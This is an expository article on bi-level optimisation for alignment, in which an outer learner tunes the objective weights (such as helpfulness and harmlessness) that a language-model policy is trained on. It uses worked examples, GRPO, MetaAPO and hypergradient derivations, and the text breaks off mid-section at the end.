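# Bi-level optimisation for alignment: learning objective weights while a policy adapts to them

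## What are the two levels, and what does each one learn?

Bi-level optimisation for alignment trains a language model on several goals at once when nobody knows beforehand how much each goal should count. Alignment means fitting the model's behaviour to what people want, which usually includes answers that are helpful, harmless, accurate and not too long. One process, the inner learner, trains the model on a mixture of these goals, and the model adapts to the proportions of that mixture. A second process, the outer learner, changes the proportions according to how the trained model turns out, because they can be judged only by the model they produce.

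The outer learner is also called the upper level, the leader or the meta-learner. The inner learner is also called the lower level, the follower or the base-learner.

### Training one policy on several rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), this distribution is called the policy, written π(y | x) for a response y to a prompt x. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters θ, the numbers inside its network.

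To train a policy towards a goal as vague as helpfulness, developers need a score. This usually comes from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit the reward model so that preferred responses tend to score higher. Under the popular Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

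One reward rarely covers everything, and different rewards often conflict. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness on the same collection of conversations. Their scores were anti-correlated because harmless answers are often uninformative. For Reddit post summaries, they paired a reward that favoured full coverage with one that in practice favoured brevity.

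The common way to combine K such rewards is a weighted sum:

R(x, y, w) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

The numbers w₁ to w_K are the objective weights (some papers call them preference weights), and R is the weighted reward. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so people can read them as percentages. The fixed sum also keeps the overall size of the reward steady, which matters because of the second part of training, the KL penalty.

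Developers seldom let a policy chase reward freely. They charge it for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The inner learner then maximises

average of R(x, y, w) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

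This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y, w) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that this maximiser is unique and traces its history: physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it for similar penalties by the mid-2000s, well before the work on language models largely rediscovered it. For a real model nobody can compute Z, since it is a sum over every possible text. Training only approximates the solution, but for a toy problem a pocket calculator will do.

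### A worked problem with three responses

Suppose a user asks how to clear a wasps' nest and the model has three possible responses. Response A gives complete instructions that involve a dangerous chemical. Response B is a refusal. Response C explains the safe steps and recommends a professional for the rest. Their rewards, written as (helpful, harmless), are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.6, 0.6) for C. The reference policy assigns each response a probability of 1/3, and β = 0.5.

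With only two objectives, a single number w sets both weights, w for helpfulness and 1 − w for harmlessness. At w = 0.5, the weighted rewards of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Dividing these by β and exponentiating gives 2.72, 2.72 and 3.32. Dividing each of those by their total gives the trained policy's probabilities.

| w | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
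| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

At w = 0.5, the compromise answer C has the highest reward of the three, but only by 0.1. The penalty is strong compared with that gap, so the policy still gives all three answers almost equal probability. With β = 0.1, the same weights would give C a probability of 0.58 and the other two 0.21 each.

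In the last two columns, harmlessness falls whenever helpfulness rises. The best achievable trade-offs form the Pareto front, which *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines as the set of achievable outcomes for which no other achievable outcome is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Always answering C gives (0.6, 0.6), which is on the front. The trained policy at w = 0.5 averages (0.54, 0.54), which is slightly inside the front because the KL penalty keeps some probability on A and B.

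### How GRPO turns a weighted reward into an update

Many recent systems do the inner training with GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the current policy generates a group of G responses. The reward models score them, and each response j gets a group-relative advantage:

A_j = (R_j − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

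Here std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage means that a response scored above its group's average, and the update raises the probability of its tokens (word fragments). A negative advantage lowers it. The algorithm limits the change in two ways. It clips the ratio between each token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow band around 1, and it subtracts the KL penalty directly from the training objective. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and set β to 0.04. GRPO uses the group average in place of the separate value network that older methods needed, so it takes comparatively little compute.

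In a group with one copy each of A, B and C, the advantages at w = 0.5 are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, using the sample standard deviation. At w = 0.2 they are −1.09, 0.87 and 0.22. The responses and their separate scores are the same in both cases, but changing the weights has turned a strong push towards C into a strong push towards B. An outer learner affects a GRPO-trained policy only through such changes in the advantages.

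The weights affect the policy only coarsely, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can erase the size of the gap between responses. Suppose a group has only two responses, A and B, with weighted rewards w and 1 − w. Any w above 0.5 yields advantages of 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so w = 0.51 and w = 0.99 have the same effect, while moving from 0.51 to 0.49 swaps the advantages. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found the same loss of information in summed rewards. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, although the gap between passing both tests and passing neither should count for more. Some variants of GRPO drop the division, which restores the size of the gap in this two-response case, but Liu and colleagues found that this helps only modestly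 with larger groups and did not improve convergence in their tool-calling experiment. They instead normalise each reward separately and then apply the weights.

The division also makes the balance between reward and KL penalty vary between prompts, so the exponential formula above is an idealised description of the policy GRPO reaches.

### The outer problem

So far the weights have been given. The bi-level problem makes them an unknown:

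choose w to maximise F(w, θ*(w))

where θ*(w) = the parameters that maximise [average of R(x, y, w) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)]

The outer learner rates its weights using the outer objective, F. This might be a score on prompts held back from training, or a target level for one of the rewards, and choosing it is a substantial question. For each candidate w, θ*(w) is the best policy under those weights, which takes a complete training run to find. F is evaluated on that policy.

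The three-response example shows why good weights can't be determined from a requirement alone. Suppose a developer wants as much helpfulness as possible while keeping average harmlessness at 0.70 or above. With β = 0.5, the right weight on harmlessness is about 0.78 (w ≈ 0.22), not the 0.7 that the requirement might suggest. If the KL penalty were weaker, with β = 0.1, the same rewards and requirement would call for w ≈ 0.43. The right weights therefore depend on the inner learner as much as on anyone's values.

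*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) states the alignment problem in this form for reinforcement learning in general. The outer level maximises G(ν, θ*(ν)) over a full set of reward parameters ν. Learning objective weights is a special case in which the K reward models are fixed and the outer level learns only the K − 1 free weights that combine them.

This two-level structure is much older than language models. In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which one firm chooses its output first and its rivals respond, so the leader must work out their response before choosing. Bracken and McGill (1973), in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*, treated the general case, in which the constraints of one optimisation problem contain further optimisation problems. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*,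 give farming subsidies as a modern example. A government sets a payment for moderate use of fertiliser, farmers then choose the amount that suits them, and the subsidy's success depends on their choices.

Machine learning researchers adopted the idea to tune hyperparameters, the settings that a developer normally fixes before training. In *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022) used weights similar to objective weights. They trained image classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to the input, and a small auxiliary network decided how much each training image should count. The weights were again non-negative and summed to one, and the network learned them from the classifier's error on a separate validation set. Chakraborty and colleagues stress that alignment adds a complication, because F depends on responses that the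 language policy itself writes. Changing the weights therefore changes the policy and the data used to judge the weights, whereas a validation set of images stays the same whatever the classifier does.

A second complication, long known in bi-level optimisation, is that the follower may have several best responses, while the notation θ*(w) assumes there is only one. If we remove the KL penalty from the example and set w = 0.6, responses A and C tie at 0.6. Any mixture of them is then optimal for the inner learner, and average harmlessness could be anything from 0 to 0.6. Pujara and Sinha describe two conventions for handling ties. The optimistic one assumes that the follower picks the optimal solution the leader would like best, and the pessimistic one assumes it picks the one the leader would like least. The KL penalty removes the tie because the exponential formula gives a single answer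 for every w. However, only the distribution over responses is unique. Many settings of a large network's parameters can produce the same distribution, and training may not reach any of the best ones, which is why Chakraborty and colleagues confine their analysis to cases with a unique optimum.

### Fixed weights, grids and one-off reward models

Most multi-objective training has no outer learner, and a developer instead picks fixed weights by hand. Lu and colleagues used three sets of fixed weights as baselines when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity were (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), (0.334, 0.333, 0.333) and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

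Hand-set weights are simple and stable, and a small mistake in them may not matter, but it is hard to predict results from them. In the GRPO runs of Lu and colleagues, the accuracy-focused setting averaged 83.2 per cent accuracy across its best checkpoints. The efficiency-focused setting, with half as much weight on accuracy, averaged 83.7 per cent and wrote shorter answers. The half-point difference is probably noise, but if weights worked like priorities, halving the accuracy weight should have lowered accuracy. Liu and colleagues offer the explanation that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. They found that even large differences in weight did not always correct this. A more reliable fix was to give the easy reward only after the hard one had passed a threshold.

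In grid search, the next step up, the developer trains one policy for each of many weight vectors, measures F for all of them and keeps the best. This solves the bi-level problem to the resolution of the grid. With two objectives and steps of 0.1, it takes 11 training runs, which a well-funded laboratory might find acceptable. Three objectives take 66 runs and five take 1,001. Gupta and colleagues rejected the approach because of this exponential growth. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) instead trains one model that takes the desired weights as part of its prompt. This took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train separate models for different weightings.

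The recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe fits a reward model once, to a static dataset of comparisons, and then trains a policy. It learns both a reward and a policy, but it is not bi-level because nothing the policy does can alter the reward. Other pipelines collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that even these fall short, because each time they refit the reward they treat the new comparisons as given and ignore how the reward shaped the policy that produced them. Accounting for that dependence cut the samples needed by up to 63 per cent in simulated robot tasks. This result supports the bi-level formulation, but it concerns whole reward functions and robot control, so it does not settle whether learned objective weights beat fixed ones for language models.

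### One weight vector, or one for each prompt or response

So far, w has meant a single global vector for the whole of training, though its values can change over time. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* (2024) presents DYNAOPT, which keeps one set of weights for all prompts and adjusts it during training. Lu and colleagues do the same in their method for cases where users have stated no preferences.

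Global weights apply the same balance of objectives to every prompt, which is hard to defend for a general-purpose assistant because arithmetic calls for accuracy and storytelling calls for variety. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that when training combines a primary and an auxiliary reward, each prompt has its own threshold, the largest auxiliary weight at which the primary goal still dominates. A single weight for all prompts therefore cannot exceed the lowest threshold, and one prompt can be enough to bring that threshold down to zero.

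Setting the weights separately for each prompt avoids the problem. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called MEAL, in which a small network takes the prompt x and outputs a weight vector w = f_ψ(x). The outer learner chooses the network's parameters ψ to optimise F(ψ, θ*(ψ)), instead of choosing K weights directly. Grid search isn't feasible here because there is no short list of candidate functions to try. MEAL also gives the weights to the policy as an input, so they affect the response directly as well as through training.

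*MAESTRO* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets weights for each pair of prompt and response, so two answers to the same question can be scored with different weights. Its outer learner, a single linear layer called the Conductor, takes the policy's internal representation of the finished text and selects which of five rewards to emphasise.

Weights that vary by response give the outer learner more freedom than a shared w. In the three-response example, no shared w can rank both A and B above C, because A beats C only if w exceeds 0.6 and B beats C only if w is below 0.4. Weights per response can do this by scoring each response mainly on whatever it does best. A and B then approach a reward of 1 while C, the sensible compromise, stays at 0.6 and drops from first place to last.

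## What should the outer learner try to achieve?

To improve its weights, an outer learner needs a way to tell good ones from bad ones. The weighted reward is unsuitable, even though the inner learner already computes it at every step, because changing the weights changes the measure as well as the policy. The easiest way to get a high score would be to put all the weight on the objective that the model satisfies most easily.

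### Why the weighted reward cannot judge its own weights

For the exact solution π_w of the inner problem, the logarithm of π_w / π_ref equals R/β − log Z. Substituting this into the inner objective cancels the rewards and leaves

V(w) = β log Z = β log E[exp(w·r / β)]

w·r is the weighted reward, and E is the average over responses drawn from the reference policy. V(w) is the best value the inner learner can reach with weights w.

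This function is convex: its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. It therefore reaches its maximum at a corner, where one objective has all the weight. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, V is 0.68 at w = 0 and w = 1 but 0.54 at w = 0.5, so an outer learner that maximised V would discard one of the two goals. At w = 1, the trained policy averages 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness.

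V is convex in the weights w. For any fixed policy, value is a straight line in w. The inner learner picks the policy with the highest line at each w, so V follows the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for reinforcement learning in general, with and without a bonus for keeping the policy random.

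The slope of V with respect to a weight is the trained policy's average score on that reward. Gradient ascent therefore shifts weight towards the objective that already scores highest. Training then raises that score further, and the gap widens. In the example, w = 0.5 is a balance point, but from w = 0.51 the weight would drift to 1.

Even the choice of corner can depend on an arbitrary constant. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* that under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to every reward changes no predicted preference. If a developer adds 0.2 to every helpfulness score, the policy at any fixed weights stays the same. But V at the helpful corner rises from 0.68 to 0.88, so maximising V now favours discarding harmlessness.

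Minimising V is more useful. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game in which the policy maximises the weighted reward, less a KL penalty, while an opponent picks the weights to minimise this total. Solving for the policy leaves the same log-average-exponential formula, which the opponent minimises. Convexity now helps, because any local minimum is global. The resulting worst-case weights equalise the average rewards of the objectives that receive weight. In the three-response example, minimising V gives w = 0.5.

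Their system, RMOD, does this while the model generates text, without training the policy. The reference model proposes several candidate blocks of text, and value networks predict how each block will affect each final reward. A short loop then finds the worst-case weights, and RMOD keeps the block with the highest weighted value. In tests with up to ten objectives, Son and colleagues obtained better worst-case rewards than the methods they compared it with.

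Without a KL penalty, actions can tie, and the weights alone are then not enough to determine the right policy. Park and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Without any penalty, the worst-case weights are equal, so the first two actions tie at 1.5. Always choosing one of them leaves the other objective at zero, whereas choosing between them at random with equal probability averages 1.5 on both. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, removes the tie as the KL penalty does and brings the policy close to this mixture.

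Worst-case weights still depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward. Adding 0.2 to the helpfulness scores moves the worst-case weight from w = 0.50 to w = 0.34, so somebody must first put the rewards on a comparable scale.

### The outer objectives in use

Existing systems judge their weights by several standards, which differ mainly in how independent they are of the weights and the training process.

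A fresh human judgement of the trained policy is the most independent standard for the outer learner. Chakraborty and colleagues use it when they apply PARL to human feedback. A target level for one reward is also independent. Methods with constraint multipliers raise a reward's weight when the policy misses its target.

Another option is a fixed sum of the rewards. Lu and colleagues, for example, state their outer problem as optimising the unweighted sum of all objectives. A fixed sum can't drift to a corner as V does, but it can make the outer learner unnecessary. If the outer objective is a sum with fixed weights v, minus the same KL penalty as in the inner problem, then w = v is the best choice by definition, because it makes the two problems identical.

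If the outer objective leaves out the KL penalty, weights that don't match the developer's priorities may score higher, but only by moving the policy further from the reference model. Suppose a developer values helpfulness twice as much as harmlessness. Training the three-response policy with matching weights (w = 0.67) gives an outer score of 0.57. Training with w = 1, which ignores harmlessness, gives 0.62 but raises the KL divergence from 0.04 to 0.24. The outer learner can therefore get around the penalty. This may not matter, or it may defeat the penalty's purpose.

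The outer learner can also minimise a held-out loss, as Holtz, Weng and Mishne did for images. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) divides a fine-tuning dataset into groups and learns a weight for each, so that a model trained on the weighted data has a low loss on a validation set. This is a good check against memorising the training data, but the validation examples must represent what people want.

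Some systems train the outer learner on the inner loss. Xu and colleagues train MEAL's weight network with gradients from the inner objective, and add a term that pulls the objective weights towards ones derived from the reward models. Without this term, both levels would share the same loss, which would provide no independent check on the weights.

Finally, the outer learner can use a signal that training already produces. The Conductor in MAESTRO learns from group-relative advantages, which require almost no extra computation. However, the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so they cannot show whether the group as a whole has improved.

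### Weights as values and weights as means

The word "weight" has two meanings in this literature. Some weights represent people's priorities, such as a weight of 0.7 on harmlessness. Others only help train the policy to reach a goal that somebody chose in advance, so they don't need to match anyone's priorities.

*MATO* (2026) treats weights as expressing what the user values. It adjusts them while a model writes, raising the weights of preferences that the text has so far neglected and lowering those of dominant ones. A regularisation term keeps the adjusted weights close to those the user originally gave, so the user's priorities still have influence.

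The idea that weights are a means to an end goes back at least to 2010. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis separated the designer's goals from the rewards given to the agent, and treated the choice of rewards as an optimisation problem. An agent with limited ability may serve its designer better by pursuing something other than the designer's goal.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) introduces a bi-level system called BARFI. The designer supplies a primary reward that defines success and an auxiliary reward meant to guide learning. The inner learner trains on a learned combination of the two. The outer learner judges the resulting policy using only the primary reward and a small regularisation term that favours combinations giving prompt, useful feedback. In one grid world, the agent earned 100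 points for reaching a goal and 50 for each visit to the centre. Adding the two rewards together encouraged it to circle the centre, whereas BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre.

Both kinds can appear in one system. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) expresses values through a preference vector, which sets how much each of five validation losses matters, giving 0.96 to one and 0.01 to each of the others. The outer learner then finds weights for the training data as a means to serve this preference. In tests on a small Llama model, objectives with more weight in the preference vector generally had better results.

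Confusing weights as a statement of priorities with weights as a means of training leads people to misread a trained system. A learned weight of 0.05 on harmlessness would be alarming as a statement of priorities, but as a means of training it might only indicate that the policy had already learned to be harmless and needed no further pressure.

### Why not train on the outer objective directly?

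Developers who trust their outer objective could use it as the reward and drop the weights. This is a serious objection, because weights can only recombine existing rewards. Suppose human judges give response C, the sensible compromise, a score of 1 and the other two responses a score of 0. With β = 0.5, no choice of w gives C a probability above 0.38. Training directly on the judges' scores raises it to 0.79.

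The usual reason for not training the policy directly on the outer objective is that it is too expensive or too sparse. This is a good argument when people do the evaluation. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every sampled response, so at 64 responses per question, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, one pass over a thousand questions would require 64,000 judgements. Choosing between 11 settings of a single weight might take a few hundred judgements per setting. The argument is poor when the outer objective is an automatic check of a mathematical answer, because each check takes the same compute at either level. Developers can also fit a reward model to a modest number of human judgements and train on that.

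BARFI's main motivation is sparse rewards, which give little guidance to an agent that rarely succeeds. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a top score of 500, BARFI scored 487 with a helpful auxiliary reward and 476 with a misleading one. Adding the auxiliary reward to the primary reward without learned weights scored 499 with the helpful one but only 9 with the misleading one. This comparison doesn't answer the objection, though, because it includes no agent trained on the primary reward alone, and a misleading auxiliary reward wouldn't affect such an agent.

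A better reply is that the inner learner is limited. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue for giving an agent different goals from its designer's because the agent's ability to achieve goals is limited. An ideal learner would not need this help, but real training stops early and follows noisy gradients. The experiments of Lu and colleagues come close to testing this directly, because their equal-weights baseline trains on almost exactly the outer objective. Under all three reinforcement learning algorithms, the weights learned by their gradient-based method matched or beat that baseline on accuracy, length and clarity. Since equal weights would be optimal for a fully trained policy, the advantage must come from the course of training or from chance.

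Another reply is that a few weights are harder to overfit than a whole policy. Go and colleagues provide indirect evidence from reward modelling. They had a language model score responses on 13 human-readable features, such as factuality and relevance, added response length as a fourteenth, and fitted one coefficient per feature to human preferences. They also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model as a conventional reward model on the same data. For each type of model, they trained two copies on separate halves of the data and used one copy to select the best of up to 256 responses. The second copy's scores matched the first's much more closely for the 14-coefficient model than for the conventional one. The small model also stayed closer to a simulated "true" preference when selecting from many responses.

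Responses chosen by the 14-coefficient model beat the unaligned model's responses 74 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 59 per cent for those chosen by the conventional reward model. Both used the same underlying language model. On a second dataset the figures were 58 and 56 per cent, a gap within experimental error.

These results support fitting only a few numbers to scarce judgements, but doing so doesn't prevent the trained policy from overfitting. The policy still has billions of parameters and can exploit flaws in each component reward, even when the weights are well chosen. The argument is also weaker when a large network sets different weights for every prompt.

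The remaining reply is that people can inspect weights. Go and colleagues could list the features that most influenced their preference score, and the order was mostly consistent across two scoring models. A developer who finds a large weight on length can act on it before training begins. Inspection is less informative when the weights are a means to a better policy, because a surprising weight may reflect how hard an objective is to learn rather than how important it is. Inspection also doesn't show how much a weight affects the policy, which GRPO's normalisation can obscure.

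The objection therefore holds when the outer objective is easy to evaluate, dense and complete, and training runs long enough to optimise it. The case for learned weights is stronger when good judgements are scarce and the existing rewards already cover most of what matters.

### Who decides what counts as better?

Learning the weights moves the value judgement in alignment to whoever defines the outer objective. The table applies several outer objectives to the three-response example, with the same rewards and β = 0.5 throughout.

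| Outer objective | Chosen w | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted value V | 0 or 1 | 0.80 at w = 1 | 0.26 at w = 1 |
| Lowest V (worst-case weights) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Equal sum of both averages | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Sum with helpfulness counted twice | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Most helpfulness with harmlessness of at least 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

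Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that the upper-level designer could be a regulatory body or a central planner. In the systems described here, the designer is usually the developer, who picks the rewards, their scales and the test data. *MATO* gives the user some of this authority through the initial weights.

With worst-case weights, nobody has to rank the objectives, but somebody still has to list them, and the list can determine the result. Suppose a developer adds a badly chosen third reward to the example, one that is always 0.1 whatever the response. The worst-case weights then go entirely to this reward, because no policy can improve it. The trained policy stays identical to the reference model and makes no progress on the other two rewards.

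### MetaAPO: a meta-learner scored by the policy's own loss

The choice of outer objective is easy to overlook when a system performs well. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaAPO, which learns how much weight to give two sources of preference data. Offline pairs of preferred and rejected responses come from an existing dataset. For online pairs, the current policy writes eight responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the best and worst. The weights balance data sources rather than objectives, although Yang and colleagues sketch an extension to several objectives.

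MetaAPO trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Each pair gets a score

ℓ = log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

where y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one. The score is always negative, and it approaches zero as the policy favours y₁ over y₂ more strongly than the reference policy does. A small network h, the meta-learner, takes the offline score ℓ_off and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. A low weight makes it more likely that the system will generate an online pair for that prompt. The policy then trains on both pairs, with weight h on the offline pair and 1 − h on the online one.

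Every eight steps, the system freezes the policy and updates the meta-learner on recent data by minimising

L_meta = −average of [h(ℓ_off) · ℓ_off + (1 − h(ℓ_off)) · ℓ_on]

MetaAPO trains its outer learner on the same weighted loss that trains the policy, so it belongs with the systems that reuse the inner loss. The gradient of this loss is the average of (ℓ_on − ℓ_off) times the gradient of h. The weight on the offline pair falls when the online pair has the higher score and rises when the offline pair does.

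Suppose ℓ_off is −0.9 and ℓ_on is −0.4. The loss is 0.9 if all the weight is on the offline pair, 0.65 if the weights are equal and 0.4 if all the weight is on the online pair. As with V, the best setting is at a corner. The meta-learner lowers its loss by favouring whichever pair the current policy already fits better. Yang and colleagues describe the difference in scores as the potential gain from online data, but a high online score means the policy already agrees with the reward model about that pair. The loss does not measure whether training on the pair would improve the policy.

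During training, the weights declined for offline pairs that the policy already fitted well and stayed low for the rest. Yang and colleagues say this reduced redundant generation, but under their sampling rule, lower weights lead to more generation. The small network, its smooth output and the short training run may have kept the weights from reaching zero.

MetaAPO nevertheless performed well. With Llama-3.1-8B, it won 47.5 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 45.3 per cent for PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 43.8 per cent for online DPO. It generated and labelled online responses for only 58 per cent of the prompts and took 186 minutes, while online DPO took 395. With Qwen2.5-7B, it led on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but ordinary DPO scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

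In further experiments, giving both sources equal weight in the policy's loss reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 39.3 per cent. A fixed curve that set the weights from the offline score reached 43.1 per cent, and a previously trained meta-learner with frozen parameters reached 45.0 per cent. Most of the improvement over equal weights therefore didn't require the meta-learner to adapt during the run. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so each figure has a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points, and the smaller gaps are uncertain.

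A plausible explanation for these results is that the loss filters out noise. Pairs on which the policy and the labeller agree may be more reliable, even if the policy has more to learn from other pairs. The learned weights would then be useful for training, but the standard for which responses are better still comes from other models. GPT-4 labelled the preference data, the reward model learned from those labels, and GPT-4o judged the benchmarks. In a human check on 50 prompts, MetaAPO's responses won 48 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4o and lost 40 per cent.

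## How does a change in the weights reach a fully trained policy?

The outer learner adjusts the weights to improve an outer objective F. Grid search requires a training run for every setting of the weights, whereas a gradient computed from a single trained policy gives the direction to move all of them. This gradient, called the hypergradient, is the derivative of F with respect to the weights, including their effect through the policy they produce.

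### Differentiating the end of training

The weights can influence F(w, θ*(w)) directly and through the trained parameters θ*(w). The chain rule separates the two:

dF/dw = ∂F/∂w + (dθ*/dw)ᵀ · ∇_θ F

The direct part, ∂F/∂w, is how F changes when the weights change and the policy stays fixed. It is zero if F depends only on the policy's responses, as a human judgement does. It matters when F depends directly on the weights, for instance because it includes a penalty on weights that stray from a user's stated priorities.

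The other part needs dθ*/dw, the change in the trained parameters for a small change in the weights. There is no formula for θ*(w), which is the result of a whole training run. Implicit differentiation gets the derivative anyway, from the condition that holds when training is complete. Write J(θ, w) for the inner objective, the average weighted reward minus the KL penalty. At its maximum the gradient is zero:

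∇_θ J(θ*(w), w) = 0

This is true for every w, so the left side must stay at zero as w changes. Changing w alters the gradient directly and also moves θ*, and the two effects must cancel:

∇²_θw J + ∇²_θθ J · dθ*/dw = 0

Solving for dθ*/dw and substituting it into the chain rule gives the hypergradient:

dF/dw = ∂F/∂w − (∇²_θw J)ᵀ · (∇²_θθ J)⁻¹ · ∇_θ F

The last factor, ∇_θ F, is the direction in which to move the parameters to improve the outer objective. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the parameters. The Hessian measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient of J changes as the parameters move, and its inverse converts a change in that gradient into a change in the parameters. The mixed derivative ∇²_θw J measures how much each weight changes the gradient. The weighted reward is linear in the weights and the KL penalty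 does not contain them, so column k of this matrix is the gradient of the policy's average score on reward k.

A one-parameter example illustrates the formula. Let J = wθ − 2θ². Its gradient with respect to θ is w − 4θ, so training ends at θ* = w/4. The mixed derivative is 1 and the second derivative is −4, so the formula gives dθ*/dw = −1/(−4) = 1/4, which matches the derivative of w/4. With ten times the curvature, the same change in w would move the parameter a tenth as far.

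### Working without the inverse

The Hessian of a model with eight billion parameters has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023) notes that even storing the Hessian is infeasible for modern networks, let alone inverting it.

The formula uses the inverse Hessian only once, multiplied by the vector ∇_θ F. An algorithm can find that product by solving a system of equations, which only requires multiplying the Hessian by vectors. *FOSSIL* (2025), which learns weights for training examples, gives the standard way to do this multiplication: the Hessian times a vector v equals the gradient of the dot product between ∇_θ J and v. Automatic differentiation can calculate this without forming the matrix, using an amount of computation proportional to the number of parameters. The system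 only has to be solved once for all the weights, because each weight then needs only the dot product of the solution with its own reward's gradient.

The conjugate gradient method solves the system by improving a guess, with one Hessian–vector product per round. The main alternative is a truncated Neumann series. If A is the Hessian with its sign reversed, which makes it positive at a maximum, then

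A⁻¹ = α · [I + (I − αA) + (I − αA)² + …]

for a small enough number α, where I is the identity matrix. In the one-parameter problem A is 4 and the answer should be 0.25. With α = 0.1, the running total is 0.1 after one term, 0.16 after two and 0.196 after three. With α = 0.6 the terms grow and the series never settles.

Truncating the series causes the largest error where the inner objective is nearly flat. If the curvature in some direction is 0.04, the true inverse is 25, but three terms with α = 0.1 give only 0.3, and getting within one per cent takes more than a thousand terms. A short series therefore understates the effect of the weights on the parameters that would move furthest if training ran to the end. Keeping only the first term is equivalent to differentiating through a single training step, as *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) points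 out, and many systems that update weights during training use this approximation.

*Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters* uses the Neumann series rather than conjugate gradients because earlier work found it more stable for neural networks. *Nystrom Method* describes both as prone to numerical instability. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis that includes the 2019 work, reports tuning millions of hyperparameters for networks with millions of weights, using only a few times the compute of ordinary training. Reinforcement learning is harder because the policy generates its own training data, and every derivative in the formula must be estimated from sampled responses.

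The derivation also assumes a single optimum that moves smoothly. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out that constraints on the inner problem create an obstacle besides ties between optima, because a constraint may start or stop binding as the outer variable changes. The paper instead differentiates the distribution of policies that the training algorithm produces.

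### An exact formula for an unrestricted policy

All of this simplifies if the policy can take any distribution over responses and training reaches the exact optimum. The exponential formula for π_w then gives

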